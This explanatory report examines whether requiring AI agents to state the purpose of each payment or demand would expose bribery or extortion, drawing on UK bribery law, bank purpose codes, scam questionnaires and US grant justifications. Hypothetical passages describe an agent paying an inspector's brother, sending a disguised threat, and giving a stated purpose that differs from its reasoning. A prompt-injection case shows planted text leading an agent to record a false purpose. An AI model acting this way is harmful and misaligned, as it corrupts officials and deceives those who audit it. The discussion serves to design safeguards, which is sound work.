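# Requiring AI agents to state the purpose of each payment or demand

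## What a purpose statement is and what it could reveal

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person or organisation (its owner), for example by ordering goods, chasing debts or paying suppliers. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for a clearing system for purchases by AI agents, describes a procurement agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and releases the payment, with no human in between. An agent with that much latitude can also commit bribery or extortion through transactions that look ordinary. One proposed safeguard requires the agent to state what each payment or demand is for before it goes through. A person or another program then compares the statement with whatever else is on file.

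Suppose a company is opening a depot in a new region, and its purchasing agent pays $8,000 to a small advisory firm for "local market advice". The firm belongs to the brother of the inspector who will rule on the company's permit next week.

This payment might be innocent. Perhaps the agent asked several firms for quotes and this one was cheapest. A company needs both market advice and permits when it moves into a place, so the two will often fall in the same month, even if the timing looks bad. Or the payment might be a bribe, made because somebody expects the inspector to hear about the fee and be grateful. The amount, the payee, the date and the bank's record of the transfer are the same in both cases.

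Whether a payment is a bribe depends on its purpose, which that record lacks. Under section 1 of the United Kingdom's *Bribery Act 2010*, a person who gives someone "a financial or other advantage" commits an offence if they intend it to induce or reward the improper performance of a function that people expect to be carried out impartially or in good faith. The recipient need not be the decision-maker, so a payment to the brother can still be an offence. Section 6, which covers foreign officials, counts a payment to a third person only if the official asked for it, assented to it or acquiesced in it, so an investigator would also have to find out what the inspector knew.

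A bribe is an advantage that someone gives to secure a decision. Extortion is a demand for money or some other benefit, backed by a threat of harm. Suppose the company's agent writes to a supplier demanding $8,000 for "unpaid storage charges" and mentions, two lines later, that it is preparing its annual report on supplier safety. If the charges are real and the report is due, this is an ordinary letter. If the agent invented the charges and expects the supplier to read the two statements together as a threat, it is extortion. The rules against bribery and extortion are intent-based prohibitions, which forbid an act because of its aim, so nobody can apply them by looking at the transfer alone.

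Whether software can have an aim in the relevant sense is a fair question. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that the law can't drop it, because in parts of criminal law the actor's intent makes the act wrong, and some laws become unenforceable if courts refuse to find intent in an algorithm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a workable definition from Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one course of action over another. The test is whether the agent would choose differently if the outcome were guaranteed. So if the agent would not hire the brother's firm were the permit certain to come through anyway, the fee was for the permit.

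This definition does not require a theory of machine minds. In principle, one could test a software agent by giving it the same task with the permit already granted and checking whether it still pays. But this test works only if the aim is the agent's own. A manager who wants the bribe paid can tell the agent to buy market advice from this particular firm, and the agent will then pay without considering the permit.

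### The terms

A purpose statement is a payer's or claimant's explanation of what a payment or demand is for, required before it goes through. It can be a purpose code, chosen from a fixed list, or a written justification in free text, such as "advice on warehouse rents and local competitors, report due on the 14th". The Bank of England's *UK recommended Purpose Code list* (2023) describes purpose codes as four letters that travel along the payment chain and show everyone in it why the payer is paying. Codes are easier for a machine to sort, but they give a checker far less to test than free text does.

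A context check compares the purpose statement with other records of the contract, recipient, price, timing and delivery. For the $8,000 fee, that means looking for a signed engagement letter and a report, and finding out what other advisers charge and who owns the firm.

Three other things are easy to mistake for one another, partly because people use the word "intent" for all of them:

- **what the owner authorised**, for example "may hire advisers for up to $10,000 each";
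- **what the agent says the payment is for**, here "local market advice";
- **the agent's reasoning**, meaning the text a language model writes before it acts (its chain of thought), which might include a line such as "the inspector's brother runs this firm, so a fee here could help with the permit".

Most technical work on agent payments is about authorisation. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes "intent verification", which checks that a transaction matches what the user "actually intended or permitted" by comparing each payment with limits the user approved. Even this much is often missing in practice. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. One contributor's draft specification, posted at the IETF, the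 body that develops internet standards, separates whether an action was permitted from what the agent actually did, and designs a record of the second. The draft has no standing as a standard. Both questions are different from asking what the payment was for.

The permit example can pass both tests. The fee is under the limit, the firm is an adviser, and the log accurately records that $8,000 went to it. *RAILS* makes a similar point about ordinary mistakes, where an agent with valid authorisation pays an honest merchant who delivers exactly what the agent ordered, but the owner still loses out because the agent ordered the wrong thing. That owner has reason to complain, whereas an owner whose agent pays a bribe may be pleased, and may have signed the authorisation so that the bribe would be paid. Signed mandates help catch agents that stray from their instructions, but they do nothing about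 owners who give corrupt instructions.

The agent's reasoning would be the most revealing of the three if one could trust it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the reasons a model writes down match what produced its action (researchers call this faithfulness). The agent writes a purpose statement for a checker, and the purpose it states can differ from the one in its reasoning.

### How a required statement could help

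The most direct benefit of a purpose statement is that other records can contradict it. An $8,000 transfer with no stated purpose is consistent with almost any explanation. If the agent has written that the payment was for "local market advice", a missing report or a price four times what other advisers charge gives reviewers a reason to question the payment.

Some of the most telling facts in the example don't depend on the statement, though. A checker with a company register and a list of pending permits could find that the payee belongs to the inspector's brother without knowing the payment's stated purpose. The statement adds only checks that need a claim to test, chiefly whether the service exists and whether the price is reasonable for it. Checking the payee and the date might therefore also have caught a bad payment that is credited to a purpose rule.

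Second, a required statement makes lying about the purpose a separate wrong, usually one that is easier to prove than the bribe. A prosecutor has to show what the payer meant the money to do to prove the bribe, but may only have to show that nobody asked for or received advice, and that the person responsible knew this, to prove the false statement. Law on false company records already works in a similar way for human bookkeepers. But an AI agent can't be fined or jailed, so the rule has to name a person or company who answers for what the agent declares. If that person honestly didn't know the statement was false, the false-statement case may fail too.

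A statement also leaves a record for later audit. The agent must commit to a purpose before the payment goes through. Otherwise, a company under investigation can wait to see what investigators have found and then pick an explanation that fits. A record also reveals patterns that no single payment would show. One fee for market advice the week before a permit ruling means little, but six such fees before six rulings, to six firms that never delivered a report, would be hard to explain. This benefit comes slowly and depends on somebody reading the file, but it doesn't require the check to be right about the first payment.

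### Four statements behind a bad payment

If the $8,000 is a bribe, what the agent writes in the purpose field will fall into one of four groups. The chance that checking the statement will expose the bribe varies greatly among them.

| Kind of statement | What the agent might write | What a check can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly bad | "To secure a favourable permit ruling" | Stop it on reading |
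| False and contradicted | "Local market advice", with no contract and no report | Stop it, if the checker holds the records |
| False but consistent | "Local market advice", with a contract and a report that someone pasted together from public sources | Nothing, from those records |
| Too vague to test | "Professional services" | Send it back for detail |

Few human bribers would openly state what a bribe was for. An AI agent might, because it could treat a fee to the inspector's brother as just another way to speed up a permit. Requiring purpose statements would take little effort and would be worthwhile even if it exposed only bribes stated this openly.

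The context check is most relevant to the second kind, but it depends heavily on the condition in the table. The bank that carries the transfer doesn't have the engagement letter. The company does, but it won't check very hard if it is the one paying the bribe. Whoever runs the check therefore needs access to the records and some independence from the owner. Advisers also often take a fee up front, so there may be no report yet on the day of payment, even if the payment is honest. The checker can then only note that a report is due and look again later.

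In the third kind, the briber has produced the supporting documents as well as the statement. A check can still find the family tie and the date of the ruling, but these make the payment suspicious without showing that the statement is false, and a checker who blocks every such payment will also block honest fees. In a harder variant, the brother's firm delivers a good report at a normal price. The statement is then true, but it hides the company's real aim in choosing the firm, which was to please the inspector. This is a laundered purpose, whereas a fabricated purpose is false. In a context check, a laundered purpose and a well-documented fabrication can look exactly alike, and both can look like an honest fee.

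A vague statement can't be contradicted because it claims so little. The only useful response is to refuse it and ask for specifics, such as what advice is being paid for, on what subject, and when it is delivered. This pushes the agent into one of the other three groups. It also delays honest payments with careless descriptions, and there are presumably far more of those than bad payments. The number of bad payments a check catches for each honest one it delays depends heavily on how rare the bad ones are.

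A purpose field on payments also misses bribes that aren't payments. The offence of bribery covers any "financial or other advantage", and the official commentary on the *Bribery Act 2010* leaves courts to decide by common sense what counts as one. An agent could bribe an inspector by giving his brother a discount or hiring his daughter, without making a payment that needs a stated purpose.

### Whether any rule requires this of AI agents

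As of late November 2026, no law or binding standard on AI agents in Britain or Singapore appears to require them to state the purpose of a payment or demand. The closest is a voluntary framework from Singapore called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, wrote it with banks and technology firms and published it on 3 July 2026. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the framework puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The checkpoint uses a single record of the agent's proposed action, its reason for proposing it and the supporting evidence. The reason given in that record is effectively a purpose statement.

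The system then confirms that the agent is registered, retrieves the institution's rules and the user's mandate, and compares the proposed action with them. According to Fintech News Singapore, it can approve the action, reject it, send it to a human, or let it through and flag it for monitoring, and it records each decision in a tamper-evident log. An institution could presumably add a rule about payees with ties to officials, but both adding that rule and using SAFR are optional. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance or expectations.

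According to Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, the SAFR paper concedes that an attacker who plants instructions in an agent's input could make the agent fabricate its account of what it did, and that the account could still be internally consistent. Boksic has a commercial interest in this problem because his employer sells software that records such activity independently, but the problem is real. It is the same case as the third row of the table, with an outsider in place of a corrupt owner.

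British policy on AI agents mostly addresses questions other than purpose statements. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the Treasury asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions need updating for agents, but does not propose a purpose statement. The Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework on agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In its November guidance, summarised in Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulator warns firms to work out which of their agents' activities need authorisation. The evidence for the United States is weaker. A status table from Chargeflow, a vendor of payment-dispute software, lists no rule or guidance on AI agents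 from the federal consumer finance regulator as of November 2026.

British companies do have an indirect reason to adopt such a check. Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* makes a company liable when someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business or an advantage, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Requiring its purchasing agent to state the purpose of each payment could plausibly count towards that defence. It is much less clear how section 7 would apply if the software chose the payee and no human meant any harm, since the Act is written for persons. Rules that require anyone who sends money to state a purpose may well cover payments that an agent starts, and banks have the longest experience with such rules.

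## Purpose codes and payment questions at banks

A payment message can include a purpose code, which banks use mainly to sort payments and match them to invoices. Some banks also try to stop scams by asking customers what a transfer is for before sending it. Neither the codes nor the question was designed to catch bribes, but both show what happens when payers, including some who mean no harm, state a purpose that is hard to verify.

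### How a code travels with a payment

ISO 20022 is an international standard for the layout of payment messages. Each message has labelled fields for details such as the payer, the payee, the amount and a code for the payment's purpose. The Payments Market Practice Group's *ISO 20022 Market Practice Guidance* (2024) describes how the code reaches the payee. The payer enters it in the instruction to its own bank (a pain.001 message). That bank copies it into the message it sends to other banks (a pacs.008), and any banks in between pass it along. The payee then sees the code on a bank statement and can use it to match the payment to an invoice.

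If the company in the permit example paid its $8,000 advisory fee this way, the message would contain lines like these, where "Cdtr" is the creditor, meaning the payee:

```
<Cdtr>
  <Nm>Example Advisory Ltd</Nm>
</Cdtr>
<Purp>
  <Cd>ADCS</Cd>
</Purp>
```

A message can hold only one purpose code. ADCS is probably the closest match on the Bank of England's recommended list of 127 codes, but the company could justify several others.

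| Code | What it covers | True of the fee? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADCS | Donation, sponsorship, advisory, intellectual and other copyright services | Yes |
| SUPP | A payment to a supplier | Yes |
| IVPT | Payment of invoices | Yes, if the firm sent one |
| FEES | Fees or charges | Yes |
| GIFT | A payment with no commercial or statutory purpose | No, since an honest fee and a bribe both have a commercial aim |

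As long as the brother's firm delivers some advice, the first four codes are all accurate, so any of them could hide the payment's real purpose. A purpose code records the type of transaction, whereas bribery law is concerned with the payer's reason for entering into it. A longer list of codes still wouldn't record that reason. ADCS also covers both consultants' fees and donations, so a checker couldn't tell them apart by code.

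Central banks that want to know why money crosses their borders use their own codes, which go in a separate field from the ordinary purpose code. The Payments Market Practice Group insists on the difference because banks along the payment chain don't use the ordinary code for regulatory purposes. Its examples of central bank codes include the French code E01, for goods, and PPL, for buying real estate in the United Arab Emirates from non-residents. One payment can need both kinds of code. In another of the group's examples, A. Patel in Britain sends money to R. Patel in India with the ordinary code SAVG, for savings, and the Indian code P1301, for family maintenance and savings.

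Japan's entry is the most interesting for bribery. Besides a purpose, the payer supplies the code NNKNI, which declares that the payment is not related to North Korea or Iran. Unlike the other codes, which describe a payment, this one denies something specific. A bribery rule could similarly require the payer to declare that the payee has no family tie to an official who is deciding a matter involving the payer. A company that paid its inspector's brother could truthfully enter "advisory services" as the purpose, but it couldn't truthfully make that declaration. A register of company owners might be enough to expose the lie.

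### The CHAPS mandate

The Bank of England operates CHAPS, the United Kingdom's high-value payment system. CHAPS moved to ISO 20022 in June 2023, and purpose codes were optional for almost two years. Since 1 May 2025 they have been mandatory for payments between financial institutions and for property transactions, where six codes apply, such as PDEP for a deposit and PCOM for the final payment on completion. The requirement will extend to all CHAPS payments from November 2027. The Bank of England's *ISO 20022* page still listed that date in late August 2026, on the day the Bank deferred a different set of message changes, probably by a year.

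The mandate binds only the banks that connect directly to CHAPS, and only for payments that customers enter through channels those banks control. According to the Bank of England's *Additional Guidance*, these channels include online banking and payment files that a corporate client submits directly. The mandate doesn't cover instructions that arrive from another bank, perhaps one abroad. The Bank of England had planned to include those in 2027, but dropped the plan after banks said they couldn't control what other people's systems send them. The mandate would therefore cover payment files that a company's purchasing agent uploads to its British bank, but might not cover payments the agent makes through a foreign bank.

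The Bank of England's *Mandating ISO 20022 enhanced data in CHAPS* (2024) gives several reasons for the policy, including crime prevention, but discusses outages at greater length. When a payment system recovers from a failure, banks may not be able to process everything at once, and the old message format gave them little means of identifying the critical payments. Codes would show which ones to send first. Other hoped-for benefits include easier reconciliation and better credit decisions. The argument for making codes compulsory is that the sending bank does the work of adding good data while most of the benefit goes to the other end of the chain, so banks would probably leave the field empty if it were voluntary.

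Requiring purpose codes did increase their use. Slides from a July 2026 webinar, NatWest's *Ready for the next milestone* (2026), report that the use of purpose codes and legal entity identifiers rose from under 10% to over 90% of payments covered by the mandate.

That is a large effect, but the figure measures only whether the field was filled in, not how many of the codes are right. It also doesn't show that the payers stated a purpose, because the Bank of England has left open who must supply the code and whether a bank may work it out itself. A bank that handles a mortgage payment could enter "property loan repayment" without asking anyone.

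BNP Paribas' *ISO 20022 for Corporates* (2025), a newsletter for the bank's business clients, explains that banks must offer the purpose field in their online systems but that the field "remains optional for the clients". Clients can pick from the whole list of more than 100 codes, and the field is blank by default. The bank recommends filling it in for property payments, but clients can ignore the recommendation. A rule about purpose statements does little to protect against payers who can satisfy it by doing nothing.

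Payers can also avoid the purpose field by choosing another payment system. A respondent to the consultation pointed out that a customer who sends £25,000 through Faster Payments, the UK's retail system, needs no purpose code, while the same sum sent through CHAPS will need one. The $8,000 fee could go through the retail system. The Bank of England did anticipate a narrower problem, that institutions might avoid the mandate by switching message formats. Banks use one type of message for their own payments and another for their customers' payments, so the 2025 mandate covers certain payments between financial institutions in both.

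### Who checks that the code is true

Mostly, nobody has to check that a purpose code is correct. The Bank of England's decision to extend the mandate summarised more than 20 consultation responses, including two objections about how hard checking would be. One respondent often acts as an intermediary and has little view of the true purpose of the payments it handles. It thought that vouching for the integrity of those who start such payments overseas would be "nearly impossible". Another said that a bank has no viable way to confirm that its own customers choose the right code in every case.

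The Bank of England replied that whoever starts a payment is generally closest to its purpose and so can supply the best data. That is true, but it doesn't help when that person is hiding the purpose. The Bank also reminded banks that money-laundering and tax rules already require them to obtain information about customers and their transactions. It argued that once codes are widely used, the industry can begin to develop ways to spot codes that don't fit the account's activity. This would be a context check, which the Bank hopes for but does not yet require.

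Some of these checks look feasible. If a payment is coded as a property deposit but goes to a personal account opened last week, the mismatch justifies a phone call. The advisory fee would pass easily because the payee is an advisory firm that regularly receives such fees, and the bank may not know that the firm's owner has a brother who inspects warehouses. The more closely a front company resembles a real adviser, the less likely this check is to catch it.

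Carelessly chosen codes are a separate problem, and several respondents expected many of them. The international list has more than 300 entries, some of which overlap. Two respondents said that customers faced with a long or confusing list choose the quickest option, choose the wrong one or abandon the payment. Another thought consumers could handle seven or eight choices at most. The Bank of England has responded by working on a shortlist.

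A wrong purpose code can help catch a bribe only if wrong codes are rare. The consultation measured no error rate, but if a tenth of honest payments had the wrong code (an invented figure), a check that flagged every mismatch would wrongly flag all of them. It would also miss any briber who picked a sensible code. The UK list does leave out the catch-all code OTHR, which respondents feared payers would use for everything. But "payment of fees" and "payment to a supplier" are nearly as vague, and checkers are unlikely to reject them.

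The Bank of England has said that, until at least the end of 2028, it won't reject CHAPS payments solely because data such as the purpose code is incomplete or incorrect. It cites financial stability, which is a serious reason because a blocked payment may be someone's house purchase or one bank's obligation to another. Until then, it relies on banks to report their own failures to comply and provide a plan for fixing them, and it monitors how they use the fields. It intends to start rejecting payments eventually, if data quality is high enough and the industry supports the change.

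An automatic check can only test what a machine can look up. Swift, the network through which many banks exchange these messages, planned to start rejecting messages with unregistered codes as part of its 2026 standards release, which it has since postponed. That would stop typing errors that produce an unregistered code, but a payment coded ADCS would go through whether or not anyone had given advice, because ADCS is registered.

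### Supporting documents in India

India requires more than a code, because it regulates the purchase of foreign currency. For payments abroad other than for imports, the payer fills in the Reserve Bank of India's *Form A2*. The form divides services much more finely than the British list, with separate codes for legal services (S1004), business and management consultancy (S1006), market research (S1016) and commission agents (S1020), and a catch-all (S1099) for services that fit no other code. The payer ticks a code and signs a declaration that the foreign exchange "is for the purpose indicated above".

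So a named person makes the statement, which the CHAPS rules don't require. The bank then signs its own certificate. It certifies that no ineligible party is sending or receiving the money and that the remittance conforms to the Reserve Bank's instructions, but not that the stated purpose is true.

Any check on the truth of the stated purpose comes from supporting documents. In a circular of July 2024, the Reserve Bank of India told banks that they could send money on the basis of the form and other related documents "if and as may be necessary", and told each bank to draw up guidelines with its board's approval. In AU Small Finance Bank's *Application and Form A2 for non import payment*, for example, the customer promises to supply whatever information or documents will "reasonably satisfy" the bank. The customer also declares that the transaction isn't designed to evade the foreign exchange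 act. Because the declaration concerns that act, a bribe that broke no currency rule could satisfy it.

The detail can be demanding. Bandhan Bank's *List of documents for handling Outward Remittance* (2026) sets out what a customer must produce for each code. For S0202, the operating expenses of Indian shipping companies abroad, the list includes:

- Form A2 itself;
- an invoice or debit note;
- an appointment letter or agency agreement, if the invoice doesn't make the relationship clear;
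- a chartered accountant's certificate that the amount has been checked against the agent's invoices and the bills of lading, which are the carrier's records of the cargo.

This is a proper context check because it compares the stated purpose with the contract, the price and evidence that a ship carried the goods, and because it involves an accountant who would risk a professional licence by lying. Mizuho Bank's *Cross Border Remittance Transaction Policy* (2026) describes the same aim of verifying that the underlying transactions are genuine in the bank's Indian business.

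A similar list would be less useful for checking consultancy payments, because the evidence of advice is a report, which the two parties to a bribe can write between them. A fake shipment is harder to document, because the forger has to produce consistent records from several unrelated carriers and ports.

Business Standard's *RBI fines HDFC Bank Rs 1 crore for non-compliance of KYC norms* reports that some importers gave India's HDFC Bank forged bills of entry, the customs declarations for imported goods, to send currency abroad. The Reserve Bank learned of the forgeries from the customs authorities and fined the bank 10 million rupees for breaking its rules on customer checks and fraud reporting. Customs was well placed to notice because it receives the genuine declarations and can check others against them, whereas the bank had only what the importers gave it. No office holds a second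 copy of the documents for an adviser's fee, so a forgery there couldn't be caught this way.

Document checks are also weaker when a payment is made before the documents arrive. HDFC Bank paid another fine, of 20 million rupees, partly because it was still waiting for bills of entry for imports that customers had paid for in advance, according to Retail Banker International's *RBI imposes penalty on three banks for regulatory lapses*. Checks on an advisory fee that a company pays up front have the same weakness.

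None of this shows how often purposes are miscoded. The closest regulatory action is a penalty of about 3.6 million rupees that the Reserve Bank imposed on Citibank for breaches in reporting transactions under the scheme that lets individuals send money abroad. Informist's *RBI fines IDBI Bank, Citibank INR 3.63 mln each* (2025) dates the penalty to March 2025. The breaches might have involved false purposes, but they could also have been late or missing entries. Fines cover only what regulators find, so they will never include a plausible false code that nobody questioned. India's system may well deter false purposes, but the penalties can't show by how much.

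### "What is this payment for?"

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The payment passes identity and authorisation checks because the real customer approved it. Banks therefore ask customers what a payment is for, and warn them if the answer suggests a scam. Scammers tell their victims how to answer the question.

Which?'s *Fraud victims refused a refund urged to ask financial ombudsman for review* (2020) describes one such victim, Miss R. She received a call that seemed to come from HMRC, the UK tax authority, because the caller had faked the number. Over two days she made several payments by phone and in a Lloyds branch. The scammers coached her to pretend she wanted to load a prepaid travel card for a long-distance holiday.

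The ombudsman accepted that Lloyds had given Miss R scam warnings by phone, but thought the script was at least as much about limiting the bank's liability as about protecting the customer. The ombudsman also thought Lloyds should have challenged the purpose Miss R gave, because the payment was substantial, went to a new payee and almost emptied her account. The article adds that banks ought to know that many fraudulent payments go onto prepaid travel cards, so the cover story was itself a warning sign.

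Another Lloyds customer, Miss Y, responded to a fake broker. TLW Solicitors' *Did a scammer get you to lie to your bank* (2023) quotes the ombudsman acknowledging that the broker had coached her. The ombudsman still found that the bank should have asked more about what the payments were for and how she had found the broker. If the bank had learned that she was buying cryptocurrency, it could have told her that such scams usually start with a celebrity advertisement and that the money usually goes first to an account in the customer's own name.

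That last step would defeat a purpose code without anyone lying. The UK list has a code, INTP, for a payment between two accounts belonging to the same person, and it would accurately describe the first transfer, although the harm comes with the next one. A respondent to the CHAPS consultation also complained that the list has no code for cryptocurrency, so a customer who wanted to warn the bank by stating the true purpose would have had no code to use.

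Follow-up questions have limits too. *Victim failed to answer scam questionnaire truthfully* (2026), from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes a man it calls Finn, who lost $65,000 in an online job scam in 2024. His bank gave him a questionnaire about scams, and he didn't answer it truthfully. The bank refused to reimburse him in full because he had authorised the payments, though it offered him $6,250 towards the loss and $3,000 for its slow investigation. Asking more questions gives a coached customer more chances to slip, but it can also leave the bank with more false answers to cite afterwards.

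Published decisions by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles such disputes in the UK, show that coaching defeats the question in some cases, but they can't show how often it does, or how many scams the question stops. The service received about 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025, of which around 20,000 came from people who had authorised a payment. Many of those customers may have faced no question, or answered it truthfully and received no useful warning. The cases that reach the service are also a skewed sample, because someone who told the bank the truth, heard a good warning and cancelled the transfer has nothing to complain about.

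One respondent to the CHAPS consultation lets retail customers choose from nine purposes and shows a fraud warning tailored to each. Such warnings may be harder to ignore than general ones. In *Case Study Investment Scams*, from the Channel Islands ombudsman (CIFO), a bank said that it had shown a couple an online warning before their first big payment and had emailed them about fraud, and that they had ignored the warnings. The consultation summary gives no figures on whether the nine tailored warnings reduced losses. A bank could test this by showing them to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves lose to scams.

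Tailoring warnings may not help customers who are being coached, because the warning depends on their answer. A victim who selects "holiday" because the caller said to will read a warning about holiday fraud, and may be reassured that none of it applies. The false answer gets past the check and also prevents the customer from seeing the warning that could have helped.

In Miss R's case, the ombudsman faulted Lloyds for failing to act on facts she had no part in supplying, namely the size of the payment, the new payee and the state of the account. A bank could have checked her story against all of these without a purpose code. UK banks now have a financial reason to look at such facts. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Londoners lodge almost 7000 fraud scam complaints*, payment firms must reimburse victims of scams involving UK bank transfers of up to £85,000, unless the customer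 was grossly negligent. A bank that accepts a coached answer may therefore have to reimburse the customer. Banks don't face this pressure over bribes, because a company that has successfully bribed an inspector won't ask its bank for the money back.

### From coached customers to misled agents

Miss R lied to her bank about the purpose of her payment because she thought she was dealing with the tax authority. She wasn't trying to commit a crime. Her own savings were already at stake, so the threat of punishment would have given her little extra reason to tell the truth. Making false purpose statements a separate offence may deter people who know what they are doing, but it does very little about people who have been deceived.

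An AI agent can be in a similar position if an attacker plants instructions in its input, a weakness that the SAFR paper concedes. The attacker might use the planted text (a prompt injection) to tell the agent to pay a certain firm and enter "software licence" as the purpose, which is close to what Miss R's caller did. Or a forged invoice might describe $8,000 of storage charges that never arose, and the agent would repeat the description. The agent's stated purpose would then match its reasoning, so a checker who read the chain of thought would find no sign of a lie. Only an outside record, such as the warehouse's log, would show that the charge was false.

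The comparison holds so far, and it suggests that a checker shouldn't trust an agent's statement merely because the agent's owner is honest, and should check the statement against evidence from somewhere the attacker couldn't write to. An invoice, a contract and a delivery note that all arrived in the same email count as one source.

An agent's stated purpose is in some ways easier to check than a bank customer's. A scammer on the phone can hear the bank's follow-up question and supply a new answer, whereas planted text usually has to anticipate the questions. The agent's owner can also log everything the agent read, while a bank has no recording of the call between its customer and the scammer. A bank can't make Miss R forget the call and ask her again, but the agent's owner can in principle run a fresh copy of the agent on the same task without the suspicious document and see whether it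 still makes the payment and gives the same purpose. These advantages are inferred from how agents work, and the bank cases don't test them. They also depend on somebody suspecting the right document.

One poisoned web page could mislead every agent that reads it, whereas a phone scammer coaches one victim at a time. If those agents all belong to different companies, each company's checker may see only one plausible payment. A bank that carries many of the payments would be better placed to notice the same purpose and payee recurring, and a shared list of codes does make this easier.

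## Written justifications for grant payments

Free text should give a checker more to test than a bank's purpose code. Since March 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has required a free-text justification from every organisation that draws grant money through its payment system. An official reads the text before the money moves. Most of these organisations are claiming back money they have already spent, so they are making a demand rather than a payment, but they still have to state what the money is for, as a purchasing agent would.

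### How officials normally check grant costs

A federal grant comes with an approved budget, and a regulation called the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR 200) sets the rules for spending it. Each cost has to be allowable, allocable and reasonable. Suppose a state agency with a job-training grant pays a consultant $8,000 for advice on local employers. The cost is allowable if the rules and the grant's terms permit that kind of spending. It is allocable if the advice helped this project rather than the agency's other work, and reasonable if a careful buyer would have paid about that much.

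Anyone applying these tests needs the budget, the contract, the invoice and probably the advice itself, so together they amount to a context check. Like any context check, they fail to flag a payment to an official's brother for real advice at a fair price.

Most of this checking happens after payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Agency Grant Disbursement, Payment Processes, and “Freezes”* (2025), grantees usually spend their own money and then ask the government to repay it, a step called a draw-down. An agency that suspects fraud or waste can take a grantee off the automated system and review its draw-downs by hand. For other grantees, the closest check is an audit. States and other bodies that spend $1 million or more in federal awards in a year must undergo a "single audit", according to *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2025) by GAO,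 the audit office of Congress. GAO also concluded there that HHS needs to oversee the findings of these audits better.

Grantees were also answerable for false statements before payment forms included a box for a written justification. The standard certification in *Points to Consider for Reimbursement of Expenses Under Active Grants*, a guide from COGR, an association of research universities, requires the signer to acknowledge that false information may bring criminal, civil or administrative penalties. One possible benefit of a purpose rule, making the lie a separate wrong, was therefore already in place.

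### Who writes the justification

President Trump issued Executive Order 14222 on 26 February 2025 as part of his cost-cutting initiative, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Under the order, agencies must record every payment with "a brief, written justification" from the government employee who approves it, and publish the justifications as far as practicable. The programme that followed is called Defend the Spend.

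Since 17 March 2025, HHS has required grantees to enter an explanation of up to 1,000 characters before they can submit a payment request. COGR points out that this differs from the order, which assigned the writing to the official. The Treasury added a similar explanation field to its own payment system that May.

The Department of Labor's *Payment Management System Mandatory Payment Request Justification* (2025), guidance for grantees paid through the HHS system, still has the department's reviewers write their own reason for approving each request. The grantee's text is supposed to "help inform" that reason. This could work well, since the grantee knows most about the spending and the reviewer has no stake in the payment. But if the reviewer copies the grantee's explanation, both statements in the file will give only the grantee's account of the facts. It isn't clear how often that happens.

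### One request, step by step

A request to the Department of Labor goes through these steps:

1. The grantee enters the amount and writes a justification for each subaccount it is drawing from. The justification must name the programme, give the dates of the spending, and list the cost categories with an amount for each that adds up to the total.
2. The Defend the Spend system, which collects new requests every 60 seconds, passes the request to a reviewer, who has three business days to act.
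3. The reviewer approves the request, asks for clarification, or rejects it, for example because it duplicates an earlier one. A question about one subaccount holds up the whole request.
4. If the reviewer approves it by 4 p.m., the money is generally available that day.
5. The grantee's name, the amount and both written reasons go on a public DOGE website.

The grantee doesn't have to attach supporting documents. The reviewer can check the sums, compare the categories with the budget and look for duplicates, but has no invoices unless someone asks for them.

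The guidance includes samples of acceptable justifications. One of them covers project spending from 15 to 31 December 2024 and lists these amounts (the total is their sum):

| Category | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Salaries | $18,790 |
| Fringe benefits | $5,400 |
| Travel | $356 |
| Supplies | $69 |
| Contractors | $140,000 |
| Indirect costs | $1,560 |
| Total | $166,175 |

The sample lists $69 of supplies separately but groups 84% of the money under the word "contractors". If $8,000 of that had gone to an inspector's brother, the same justification would still be true, and combining his fee with other contractors' bills would hide it without a cover story. The sample also breaks the department's own rules. It omits the programme's name, which is the first item on the list of minimum contents, and the required breakdown of contractual costs.

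Publishing the justifications makes it harder to add the missing detail. The department forbids personal information in them because they go online. *Payment Management System (PMS)* (2025), a letter from the Administration for Children and Families, the HHS agency that funds child care and family support, also tells grantees to leave out names and proprietary information. The most useful fact for detecting a concealed bribe is who benefits, and a public statement is a poor place to record that. A company could keep its purchasing agent's statements private and require names in them, but it would then lose anything outside readers might have noticed.

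Reviewers send back statements that are too vague. The Office of Head Start's *Defend the Spend Recipient Guide*, a webinar for preschool programmes, shows a request that was returned because its justification was just "payroll". The approved example gives amounts, cost categories and dates. These details make the request easier to check against a budget, but they are still only the grantee's own statement.

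The Education Department requires much shorter justifications. Higher Ed Dive reports that a memo of 28 September 2026 required them from all of the department's grantees from 1 November, with a limit of 255 characters. Each must give the programme, the expense categories and amounts, and the start and end dates. Labor's sample runs to about 325 characters, so it wouldn't fit. Cut down to dates, categories and amounts, it takes about 115, which leaves plenty of room for the programme's name. The shorter limit therefore allows nearly everything a reviewer needs for the accounting, but leaves very little space to say what the contractors did.

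### Receipts and photographs

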